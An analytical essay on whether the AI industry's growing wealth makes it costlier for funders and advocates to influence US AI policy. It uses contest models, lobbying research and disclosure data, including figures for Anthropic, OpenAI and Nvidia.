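# Does influencing AI policy become more expensive as the industry grows wealthier?

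## Defining the price of policy influence

A philanthropic funder has $10 million for work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States and must choose between spending it this year and spending it in three years. AI companies are growing fast, and they pay people to influence the same laws and officials as the funder. If their growth makes it more expensive to change policy later, the funder should spend the money this year. If it does not, the funder has reasons to wait, because the money would earn a return and the funder would learn more about which policies deserve support.

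People who work on AI policy disagree about whether influence is becoming more expensive. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay for donors to AI safety (work on preventing serious harm from AI systems), argues that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because political windows close and attention becomes harder to win. Anton Leicht's 2026 essay *The Flood* reports that the leading safety groups in Washington take nearly the opposite view of legislation. They believe Congress will offer better bills later because public concern about AI is rising. Both views could be right, because "cost" has several meanings here. The cost also depends on who is paying. Below, "advocate" means anyone outside the industry who tries to influence policy, whether towards stricter or lighter rules.

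### What the money pays for

Lobbying means contacting legislators, their staff or executive officials to shape what they decide. The federal disclosure statute, in the text that GovInfo publishes, also counts planning, research and background work as lobbying activities if the person doing them intends them for use in such contacts. Small efforts stay out of the public record because registration is required only above a threshold. Under guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, that threshold is $16,000 a quarter in lobbying expenses for an organization with its own lobbyists and $3,500 in income for a lobbying firm.

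Outside groups also spend money to influence who holds office. Since 2010 they have done so mainly through super PACs, political action committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. As Briffault explains in *Super PACs* (2012), an ordinary PAC can both contribute to candidates and spend independently. A single donor may give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000 across the primary and general elections, so larger sums go to super PACs or to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors.

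Grassroots campaigns try to influence officials through voters. The Internal Revenue Service defines grassroots lobbying as an effort to influence legislation by affecting the opinions of the general public or some part of it. A familiar example is a television advertisement that asks viewers to call their senator.

Funding research is a slower way to influence policy. A foundation pays a university or think tank to study a problem, draft a model bill or train people who later take government jobs. Tax law favors this kind of spending. Donors can deduct gifts to research charities, which may do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to advocacy organizations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which may lobby without limit. A $1 million gift to a think tank therefore costs a donor in the top tax bracket roughly $650,000 after the federal deduction.

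### Who takes part

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts three kinds of business as the AI industry's core: developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta; suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia; and investors such as the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. These businesses do not all want the same things. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that Nvidia's lobbyists have worked on international trade in semiconductors, which matters much more to a company that wants to sell chips to China than to one that only buys chips. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) expects AI to widen the policy differences between technology companies of different sizes and business models.

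The companies also finance opposing sides in elections. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a super PAC that gets much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposed a congressional candidate who had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill. Anthropic has funded a rival effort. A safety advocate may therefore find one AI company opposing a bill and another supporting it.

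Outside the industry, record labels, publishers and other copyright owners want payment when developers train models on their works. Safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation want binding rules on the most capable systems. Groups that oppose regulation warn that state rules will slow the industry down. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes Targeted Victory, a Republican firm, as central to their campaign. More than 100 organizations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg Law story reposted by Mehlman Consulting.

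Few philanthropic funders pay for the safety side. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy supply most of the money, and the Future of Life Institute and the newer OpenAI Foundation also hold large sums.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Industry spending is what companies and their trade groups spend on lobbying and elections. It makes headlines and is the easiest of the four to look up, but it is a poor guide to the price any one advocate faces because the totals cover so many subjects. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, while Anthropic's listed military procurement and AI in health care. Money spent on selling software to the Pentagon does little or nothing to stop a bill on safety testing.

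Another price is the cost of inputs, such as a lobbyist's monthly fee, a policy analyst's salary, or thirty seconds of television time. These costs can rise for reasons unrelated to the industry's opposition. Advertising, for example, costs more in an election year. Leicht points out that only a handful of safety organizations have experienced political operatives, and that many AI company employees will have money to give as their companies go public. If those new donors try to hire the same few people, salaries will rise even if the industry spends nothing more.

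The price of influence is what an advocate must spend to raise the chance of a chosen policy outcome by one percentage point. Suppose $10 million would raise a bill's chance of passing from 20% to 25%, a price of $2 million per point. If the same $10 million in three years would raise it only from 20% to 22.5%, the price will have doubled to $4 million per point. Nobody can observe these chances directly, so every such figure is an estimate. Each figure also applies to only one outcome. A symbolic resolution may cost far less per point than a licensing law and still be a bad purchase.

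Upkeep is the cost of defending a policy after it has been adopted. Opponents can sue, ask an agency to write weak rules, cut the enforcement budget or go to a higher level of government. In the United States, that last option is preemption, a federal law or action that overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, two members of the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Even when such work succeeds, it only preserves existing protection. If a law cost $20 million to pass and costs $1 million a year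 to defend, a funder who wants it to last ten years should count its total price as $30 million.

Industry spending can grow much faster than the price of influence. In a hypothetical case, AI companies spend $30 million a year on lobbying, including $3 million against a law that would make developers report serious accidents. A safety group that supports the law pays $1 million for each percentage point it adds to the law's chance of passing. Three years later, the industry's lobbying spending has tripled to $90 million a year, but nearly all the extra money goes to lobbying on data center permits, chip exports and military contracts. Spending against the accident-reporting law has risen only to $3.3 million, and the group's price has risen by 2%, to $1.02 million per point.

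The price can also rise while the industry's total spending stays the same. Suppose the industry spends $30 million in both years. At first neither political party has a view on accident reporting, and a point costs $1 million. Then a president from one party takes up the idea, and legislators from the other party oppose it because he did. The group must now persuade people who have a partisan motive to refuse, and a point costs $2.5 million. Readers discussing *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a 2025 essay, disagreed about whether this had already happened. One argued that the Biden administration's adoption of some safety measures was enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a previously neutral subject, while others thought the opposition was shallow. Companies could also raise the price by moving money they already spend. If they shifted another $3 million from permits to fighting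 accident reporting, they would double their spending against it without changing their total.

Two ratios link an industry's growth to the advocate's price. Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity, usually lobbying spending here, that goes with a 1% change in another, usually company size. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company that is 10% larger spends about 5% more on lobbying. Pass-through is the percentage rise in the advocate's price divided by the percentage rise in industry spending. In the invented case, spending tripled, a rise of 200%, and the price rose by 2%, so the pass-through was 1%. The usual claim that a richer industry makes influence more expensive holds only if both ratios are well above zero. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a pass-through of 20%, companies that grow by 10% would spend about 5% more on lobbying, and the advocate's price would rise by about 1%.

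Pass-through could exceed 100%. Leicht argues that opponents can derail a spending effort by drawing enough hostile attention to it, using a fraction of its funds. Where that holds, a small rise in industry spending could raise the price a lot.

### The status quo, public attention and going first

The price also depends on whether the advocate wants to change policy or block a change. A bill in Congress has to get through committee, pass both chambers, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature, while an opponent only has to stop it at one of these steps. Blocking a change is therefore easier than making one. Because of this status quo advantage, a company trying to kill a bill and a safety group trying to pass it can face very different prices. After a law passes, the advantage moves to its defenders. For example, companies that want Congress to preempt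 state AI laws now have to win over 60 senators.

Salience is how much attention the public and the news media pay to an issue. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2012) writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, also contrast quiet issues, where companies can shape the rules with few people looking, with noisy ones. If Culpepper's rule applies to AI, growth could give the industry more money to spend against an advocate but make that money less effective, because a larger industry is also in the news every day. But attention also makes advocates' work harder, since it brings in more groups who want a legislator's time and can turn a technical question into a partisan one.

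*We need unhobbled donors* relies heavily on first-mover advantage, the extra influence that comes from lobbying on an issue before others do. It argues that whoever first supplies the vocabulary and the draft bills gets more influence for less money. This advantage depends on how crowded an issue is, not on how rich the industry has become, though the two are easy to confuse. An advocate can still be first on a new question in a very rich industry.

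### Three routes from growth to a higher price

One reason companies may spend more on influence is that they have more money. They can hire more lobbyists, buy more advertising and give more to super PACs, and they may do so without any particular policy in mind. If this is the main reason, industry spending should follow revenue and profits, on low-profile issues as well as contested ones, and even in years when little is before Congress.

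Another route runs through the stake, which is the money or other value that a party gains or loses depending on how a policy turns out. A company's stake in export rules is modest if it has $100 million in sales to China and large if it has $10 billion, whatever its profits elsewhere. Spending does not rise in fixed proportion to the stake. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) starts from the puzzle that political spending is so small compared with the sums that depend on government decisions. Other parties' stakes grow as well. The more money developers make from models trained on books and songs, the more copyright owners stand to gain from a rule that makes developers pay, so rising stakes can also bring an advocate richer allies.

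The last route is threat, which is separate from the stake and means how likely the industry thinks it is that a costly policy will pass soon. A rule that would cost a company $1 billion and has a 10% chance of passing amounts to an expected loss of $100 million. If the chance rises to 30%, the expected loss triples, even though the company's wealth and the cost of the rule haven't changed. Campaign Legal Center describes corporate political spending as heaviest when policymakers are about to make major decisions. Industry growth would increase the threat mainly by attracting more bills.

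The three usually rise together in real industries, so the useful cases are those where they don't. The table shows what should happen to industry spending in four such cases if only one route operates.

| Case | Wealth | Stake | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits double and no costly bill is in sight | Rises on all issues | Rises where the new profits depend on policy | Stays flat |
| A costly bill gains votes while profits are flat | Stays flat | Stays flat | Jumps on that bill, then drops if the bill dies |
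| Profits collapse just before the vote | Falls | Falls only if the bill would now cost less | Stays high |
| Two companies are equally rich, but the bill would hurt only one | Both spend the same | The exposed company spends more, even years ahead | The exposed company spends more once a vote is near |

How much higher industry spending raises an advocate's price depends on why companies spend. A rich company's general spending is spread over many subjects and may barely affect the bill an advocate supports, whereas spending in response to a threat targets that bill directly.

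The routes have different implications for a funder with $10 million. If wealth matters most, the price rises a little every year, so money spent earlier buys somewhat more. If the stake matters most, influence is cheapest before companies earn much from whatever the rule would restrict, and that time differs from issue to issue. Threat is harder to plan around, because in any year a campaign that looks likely to win can provoke the spending that makes winning expensive. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* responds to the worry that advocacy stirs up opponents by arguing that delay would not avoid them, and that safety groups that warned of disaster for years without proposing a law would instead lose credibility. That may well be right, but it is a reason to expect opposition at any date and does not show that opposition costs less to overcome now.

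## Calculating how an opponent's spending changes the price

Economists have a standard formula for contests in which both sides pay whether they win or lose. Gordon Tullock, who studied how people spend money to win government favors, introduced it in 1980. If advocates spend *a* and the industry spends *b* on the same policy, the advocates' chance of winning is their share of the total spending, *a*/(*a* + *b*). If each side spends $10 million, the advocates have a 50% chance of winning, which falls to 20% if the industry raises its spending to $40 million.

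Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* applies this kind of formula to lawsuits, wars and election advertising as well as lobbying. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) still uses a version of it, in which the players have unequal stakes and costs. Here *b* is only what companies spend against the policy in question, and *a* is what everyone on the advocates' side spends, so a funder's $1 million adds to what other groups already spend.

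### The cost of a target and the cost of the next point

To find what a funder must spend for a chosen chance of winning, *p*, we can set *p* equal to *a*/(*a* + *b*) and solve for *a*, which gives *b* × *p*/(1 − *p*). An even chance costs as much as the industry spends, a 75% chance costs three times as much, and a 90% chance costs nine times as much. For any target, the cost rises in proportion to *b*, so the pass-through is 100%.

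Most funders, however, buy only a few extra percentage points of probability, and the price of those points changes differently. One more dollar from the advocates raises their chance by *b*/(*a* + *b*)², so one more percentage point costs about 0.01(*a* + *b*)²/*b*. The table shows this cost for advocates who already spend $10 million.

| Industry spending against the bill | Advocates' chance | Cost of the next point | Total cost of an even chance |
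|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 80% | $0.63 million | $2.5 million |
| $10 million | 50% | $0.40 million | $10 million |
| $40 million | 20% | $0.63 million | $40 million |
| $100 million | 9% | $1.21 million | $100 million |

For advocates, the next percentage point in their chance of winning is cheapest when the two sides spend the same amount, because the outcome is most uncertain then. An extra dollar changes their chance less when either side far outspends the other. If the advocates spend $10 million and the industry increases its spending from $2.5 million to $10 million, the next point becomes more than a third cheaper for the advocates. They are still worse off, because their chance of winning falls from 80% to 50%.

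For small changes in *b*, the pass-through on the next point is 1 − 2*p*, so an opponent's spending raises the price most when the chance of success is low. The pass-through is zero at a 50% chance, 60% at a 20% chance and 80% at a 10% chance. At a 20% chance, a 10% rise in industry spending makes the next point about 6% more expensive.

Spending by allies also raises the price. If other groups doubled the advocates' total from $10 million to $20 million while the industry spent $40 million, the price of the next percentage point would rise from $0.63 million to $0.90 million. If both sides doubled their spending instead, the advocates would still have a 20% chance, but the next point would cost $1.25 million, twice the original price.

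The status quo advantage acts as a multiplier on the industry's spending. If stopping a bill is four times as easy as passing one, $10 million of opposition has the same effect as $40 million of support, and advocates who also spend $10 million win only 20% of the time. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) calls this kind of difference "strength" and distinguishes it from "motivation", which is how much each side values winning.

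### When both sides choose what to spend

So far *b* has been fixed. In practice, companies choose it after looking at what the other side is doing. Suppose each side spends up to the point where another dollar raises its expected gain by exactly a dollar. If the advocates' stake is A and the industry's is B, neither side wants to change its spending when the advocates spend A²B/(A + B)² and the industry spends AB²/(A + B)². The advocates' chance of success is then A/(A + B).

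If winning is worth 100 to both the industry and the advocates, each side spends 25 and wins half the time. If winning becomes worth 400 to the industry, it spends 64, the advocates cut back to 16, and their chance of winning falls to 20%. The advocates cut back because, if they kept spending 25 against the industry's 64, raising their chance by another percentage point would cost 1.24 but be worth only 1 to them.

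*Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) found the same pattern in a wider family of contests. The underdog spends less when the favorite's stake grows, but both sides spend more when the underdog's stake grows. If copyright owners joined the advocates and raised their combined stake from 100 to 200, the advocates would spend 44 and the industry would increase its spending from 64 to 89. The advocates' chance of winning would still rise to 33%.

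In the first example, the advocates stop spending when another point costs 1, both before and after the industry's stake quadruples. After it quadruples, they spend less and have a lower chance of winning, but a researcher who recorded only what they paid for their last point would find no change.

Wealth is not a variable in these formulas, so it matters only if a side cannot afford what it would like to spend. Suppose the stakes are 100 each but the industry has only 5 to spend. The advocates then spend about 17 and win about 78% of the time. Without that limit, both sides spend 25 and have even odds. More wealth changes nothing after that, because an industry that wants to spend 25 will spend 25 whether it has 100 or 100,000. In this model, the wealth effect described earlier applies to an industry of cash-poor start-ups and ends once companies can afford every fight they care about. Further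 growth can then affect the price only by changing how much is at stake.

The model treats a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor. *The Power of Money*, by Schroyen and Treich, drops that assumption and finds two opposing effects. Wealth makes spending on lobbying less of a sacrifice, but it also makes the prize matter less. Which effect is stronger depends on the type of contest, and the paper concludes that the theory does not support a general claim that the rich lobby more.

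Higher input costs can hurt advocates as much as a richer opponent can. In Corchón's version, the chances of winning depend on each side's cost per unit of effort divided by its stake, so doubling lobbyists' fees for the advocates alone has the same effect as halving their stake. If the stakes were equal to begin with, the advocates' chance would drop from 50% to 33% with no change on the industry's side.

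### The missing money

In this model, two sides that each have 100 at stake spend a total of 50. Real political spending is a far smaller fraction of the stakes. Tullock pointed this out in 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million and hundreds of billions depended on government decisions. Ansolabehere and colleagues showed that the gap, known as Tullock's puzzle, persisted in 2000. Defense contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in a year when the government bought $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. If contributions bought policy at those rates, companies should have been eager to give more. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500 had no PAC, and the average PAC contribution was $1,700 when the legal limit was $10,000.

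Ansolabehere and colleagues estimate that individuals gave $2.4 billion of the nearly $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, or about $115 each from 21 million people. Donors giving $115 can hardly expect a subsidy in return, so they conclude that most political giving is a form of consumption, like giving to charity, and that it should grow with donors' incomes. Spending on governors' races between 1976 and 2000 fits this conclusion. It rose by about 1.2% when a state's personal income per head rose by 1%, while the size of the state government made no detectable difference. Wealth therefore does drive giving by individuals, even though it plays no part in the contest model.

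They also asked whether contributions change votes. In nearly 40 earlier articles, about three out of four estimates showed no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They then ran their own test on the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's scores of how often each member voted its way, from 0 to 100. In the simplest comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared each member only with that member's own record over time, the effect of money disappeared.

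That is good evidence that PAC checks rarely buy roll-call votes, but weaker evidence about influence in general. Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions in 1997–98, and much of what lobbyists want happens before any vote. Some votes are also exceptions. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that without $192,000 in contributions, the sugar subsidy would have lost 203–210 in 1985. The sugar program was worth about $1.1 billion a year to producers.

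Their description of who gives is also out of date. Super PACs did not exist in 2003, and *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* reports that the share of contributions from the wealthy has grown nearly fivefold. It argues that this money does change how politicians vote. If small donors no longer dilute the large ones, one of the 2003 explanations for the puzzle has weakened.

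### What energy lobbying bought

Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015) comes closest to a real-world version of the contest model. She tracked 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007–2008, of which only 45 became law. She followed policies instead of bills because Congress often moves a provision from a failed bill into one still under consideration, as it did when it put a solar tax credit into the 2008 bank bailout. She grouped the largest companies and trade associations into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, renewables) and recorded which of them lobbied for or against each policy.

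Comparing pass rates would make opposition look helpful, because companies are more likely to fight over a policy that might actually pass (the threat route). Policies that drew lobbying from both sides passed 14% of the time, compared with 8% for policies that only supporters lobbied on. To account for this, Kang fitted a contest formula with two changes. Each policy has a starting chance of passing before anyone lobbies, and spending is raised to a power, which she estimates at 0.29. With a power that low, spending 45 times as much only triples the effect.

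Kang found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points on average. A coalition lobbying alone could spend $3 million to lower the chance of an otherwise certain policy by 1.2 points. Spending the same amount to support a policy that otherwise had no chance would raise its chance by 0.05 points, at a price of about $60 million a point. Where both sides lobbied, about a fifth of their effects cancelled out.

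She nonetheless estimates average returns of 137% to 152%, because the policies were so valuable. A typical one was worth $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. Shifting the chance of enactment by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore be worth $802,000, nearly three times what the coalition spent. *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang, 2015), a shorter piece for general readers, puts the value of all the policies to the major oil companies at over $400 billion, against $160 million of lobbying.

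If this is right, it explains much of Tullock's puzzle. Companies spend little because the returns diminish sharply. The first dollars earn a great deal but the last dollar only pays for itself, so high average returns do not mean that companies should spend more. Kang thinks some of the puzzle remains, since lobbyists could apparently charge their clients much more than they do.

The high returns Kang estimated follow partly from an assumption. Disclosure reports list each company's total lobbying spending but not its spending on each policy, so she divided up the totals by assuming that every coalition spent until its last dollar broke even. If gains grow with spending to the power 0.29 and the last dollar earns a dollar, the average dollar must earn about $3.50 before accounting for fixed costs and rivals' reactions. So the study shows that a contest model can fit lobbying data reasonably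 well, but it isn't an independent test of the model. Her policy values can be checked against one outside source, the stated budgets of 27 policies, most of them for renewables. These averaged $736 million, close to her estimate of $770 million for a policy that directly affects the renewable coalition.

The gap between opposing and supporting is less certain. The range of uncertainty around the 1.2-point figure includes zero, and Kang reports that the asymmetry may disappear with a different formula. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* supports her main estimate, reporting that lobbying on the 2009 climate bill was significantly more effective when it came from companies that expected to lose money than from those that expected to gain. Kang also excluded environmental groups because they spent only 6% as much as the energy sector. The supporters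 and opponents she studied are nearly all businesses, so the price for a public-interest group could be quite different.

### Free riders and divided industries

Dickson et al. list several other explanations that theorists have offered for low spending, including fear of losing the money, unequal stakes, uncertainty about the number of rivals, and free-riding. Free-riding matters most for predicting *b*. If one company pays to defeat a bill that would burden its whole industry, the other companies benefit without paying.

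Suppose the industry with a stake of 400 is instead four companies with stakes of 100 each. Each company weighs a dollar of lobbying only against its own 100. As long as every extra dollar costs a company the same, Corchón's equations imply that the four together spend what one of them would spend alone, which is 25 instead of the undivided industry's 64. Advocates with a stake of 100 then win half the time instead of a fifth. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* proves a related result that when groups compete over a shared prize, total spending stays below the average individual stake.

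How an industry grows therefore affects *b* more than how much it grows. Adding companies of the same size barely changes *b*, but *b* rises if the largest company's stake grows. If one of the four companies had 250 at stake and the others 50 each, the large one would pay for the whole campaign, spending 51, and the advocates' chance would be 29%.

If the four companies could bind themselves to act as one, they would be back at 64. Trade associations exist partly to overcome free-riding. In Kang's data, eight of the 55 biggest spenders were associations, and every energy company among the 55 belonged to at least one.

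Advocates free-ride too. Millions of people may each have a small stake in safer AI, but hardly any will pay for lobbying. The "advocates' stake of 100" in these examples applies only if someone, usually a large donor, is willing to act on it.

Corchón shows that a larger group can spend more or less than a smaller one, depending on the prize. This qualifies the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that free-riding makes large groups weaker than small ones. A liability shield protects every company in full, however many there are. For a prize like this, a larger group spends more in total, although each member spends less, if each extra dollar costs a company more than the last. A fixed pot of subsidies has to be divided, so each company's share shrinks as the group grows, and a small group can outspend a large one.

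Companies may also end up on opposite sides. Suppose AI companies spend $40 million against a bill and outside advocates spend $10 million for it, giving the bill a 20% chance of passing. If one company with $10 million changes sides, supporters have $20 million and opponents have $30 million. The chance doubles to 40%, while the companies' total spending is still $40 million. The next percentage point now costs $0.83 million instead of $0.63 million, but advocates would still prefer the new situation. If the company had stayed out instead, the chance would have been 25% and the next point would have cost $0.53 million. Raymond La Raja argues in Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* that such splits are normal across American business.

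### How far to trust the formula

Tullock's formula has reasonable theoretical support. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya group the justifications for such formulas into four types and find that all four can produce the family that includes Tullock's. Some of its conclusions also hold under other formulas. More opposition lowers the advocates' chance of winning and raises the cost of restoring it, and a company's stake in a particular bill predicts its spending better than how much money it has.

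The dollar figures are much less reliable. Under the formula, a side that spends anything is certain to win if its opponent spends nothing. But in Kang's data, supporters lobbied unopposed on 225 policies, and 8% of those became law. Most policies fail because Congress never takes them up.

Results also change considerably if winning depends on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio, as Hirshleifer pointed out. Suppose each side spends $10 million, and a difference formula and Tullock's both give a 50% chance of winning and a cost of $0.40 million for the next percentage point. If the industry then raises its spending to $40 million, the next point costs $0.63 million under Tullock's formula and $2.2 million under the difference formula. Kang's estimates imply almost no change. In her formula, for a policy with a 10% starting chance, an increase in opponents'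 spending from nothing to $3 million raises the price of the supporters' next point by about 1%, because neither side's spending has much effect on the outcome. A funder can use the contest model to work out which facts to look for, such as the bill's current chance and the largest opponent's stake, but should not put its prices in a budget.

All of these formulas cover only policies already before Congress. Kang points out that lobbyists may do their most valuable work earlier, by keeping ideas from ever becoming bills. The formulas also treat each contest as a single event, although advocates often hope that a bill that fails this year will pass later. Of the 493 energy policies in Kang's data that failed in 2007–2008, only two became law in the next four years. Both were meant to prevent oil spills and passed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

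## Measuring how AI industry spending grows with size

The contest formula requires *b*, the money that companies spend against one particular policy, which no public record contains. The closest substitute is each company's total spending on federal lobbying, which it must report every quarter. We can compare those totals with the company's revenue to estimate elasticity, the first of the two ratios that link an industry's growth to the price an advocate pays.

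### What companies have to report

An organization with its own lobbyists files a quarterly report of its total federal lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The report also lists the lobbyists, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the subjects they raised, but it does not break down spending by subject. Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client, listing the income they received from that client.

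Adding up every lobbying report that names a company counts some money twice. Suppose a company spends $1.5 million on lobbying in a quarter, including $500,000 on outside firms. It reports $1.5 million, because its total has to include what it pays others to lobby for it. The firms report the same $500,000 as income, so a researcher who adds all the reports gets $2 million. It is safer to use the company's own report where there is one, and to use the outside firms' reports only for a company that has no lobbyists of its own. Trade associations cause the same problem, because companies report the part of their dues that pays for lobbying and the association reports that money again.

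Even the company totals are not strictly comparable. A company may use the tax code's definition of lobbying instead of the disclosure law's, and the tax definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the general public. Some work also falls outside both definitions. Someone who spends less than 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so a former senator can advise a company on whom to call without appearing in any report.

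### Deciding what counts as AI lobbying

Because the reports do not itemize spending, estimating a total for AI requires searching their subject descriptions for keywords. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* does this for outside firms and finds that they earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Its keywords include "chatbot" and "large language model", but also "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses". If a report mentions AI alongside other subjects, the total includes the whole fee. It excludes companies' own reports, where most of the largest companies' spending appears.

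The $130 million also includes money from the AI companies' opponents. The record labels' trade group paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 to defend copyright, and the songwriters' group ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Other clients lobby to sell their products. According to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026), Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to the government, paid five firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic or OpenAI paid outside firms.

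Some of the growth comes from relabeling existing work. The head of a technology trade group told Bloomberg Government that people who already lobbied on technology have probably rebranded themselves as AI lobbyists. Conversely, Sludge notes that many organizations probably describe AI-related work in other words, such as "energy infrastructure".

Even totals from the same news organization may not be comparable over time. Oprysko reports $53 million of AI-related income for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But Bloomberg Government had described $37.2 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 as a record. The earlier $39 million and the later record can't both be right under the same definition, so the increase from $37.2 million to $53 million probably reflects a change of method as well as real growth.

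Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing fees, but it gives equal weight to a lobbyist who spends all year on AI safety and one who mentions AI once in a meeting about hospitals. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, worked on AI in 2025, an increase of 168% since 2022. Sludge also reports a second count from the same study, which rose by 265% to 6,110. This larger figure must include some of the 3,570 lobbyists more than once, perhaps once for each client.

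### State and European records

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI measures in 2025, and federal reports cover little of the lobbying on them. Each state sets its own disclosure rules. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their payments every quarter, while some other states require much less. A national data series would have to combine different definitions and reporting periods, and it would still miss spending in the states with the weakest rules.

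The European Union's transparency register lists lobbying costs only in broad ranges. A company that reports €100,000 to €199,999 for a year could nearly double its spending without changing its entry. The register is more useful alongside the European Commission's published lists of meetings. In 2023, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission members registered were with the AI industry, according to a tally cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

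### Influence outside the records

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out how companies influence American policy. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most in AI policy.

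Agenda-setting, the study's term for influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. A company might host a workshop on the risks of AI, or publish a voluntary safety policy that legislators then use as the starting point for a law. Advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, private dinners and panel events, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered influence through academic research, such as funding a laboratory or lending it computing power, and nine covered companies' control over information about their own systems.

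Only advocacy corresponds closely to what lobbying reports measure. Much of the rest appears in companies' accounts as research grants, public relations or product documentation, if it costs anything extra. One interviewee said that companies sometimes pay for positions inside government that have no public funding. Bloomberg Government reports that the defense company TurbineOne works with a large lobbying firm on its AI message. The firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees stay private.

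The counts do not show which channel is most effective or most expensive. Interviewees chose from a list the researchers prepared, and they may have found agenda-setting easier to observe than, say, private threats. The interviews also took place before AI companies and their executives began giving large sums to super PACs, and only four interviewees treated donations and gifts as an important channel. Still, the study shows that the reported totals are a minimum. If AI companies increase their research grants faster than their lobbying budgets, an elasticity based on lobbying alone will be too low.

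### Which companies lobby

*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2014) found that only about 10% of publicly traded American companies lobbied in a typical year between 1998 and 2006. Those that did were much larger than the rest. Companies rarely started or stopped lobbying, and one that lobbied in a given year had a 92% chance of doing so the next year.

That persistence could just mean that some companies always have more reason to lobby. Kerr and colleagues used a statistical model to separate this from the effect of having lobbied before, and still found evidence of a cost of getting started. A new entrant has to find lobbyists, learn the procedures and get to know officials, but does not have to repeat all that the following year. The researchers also studied the sharp fall in 2004 in the yearly limit on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers. Most of the companies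 that responded already lobbied on other subjects and could add immigration.

If AI companies behave the same way, a dispute that leads them to start lobbying in Washington will keep their spending higher long after it ends. An established lobbying office is also a greater threat to an advocate than its current budget suggests, because the company can use it to oppose a new bill within days.

Later research gives two reasons to be careful with any correlation between size and lobbying. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti examined mergers between 1999 and 2017 and found that lobbying tended to rise after companies combined. This fits the contest model's result that concentrated stakes bring more spending. In *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, Huneeus and Kim found that lobbying also increases company size, with 10% more lobbying raising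 revenue by about 3%.

### Three AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The two AI developers started with small lobbying budgets. In 2023, Anthropic spent $210,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and OpenAI spent $260,000, according to PowerMap (2026). The table covers later years and adds Nvidia.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
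|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.7–1.3 million (estimate) | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Nvidia | $0.7 million | $4.9 million | $1.2 million (estimate) | $1.25 million |
| All three | $3.2–3.8 million | $11.0 million | $3.8 million | $4.4 million |

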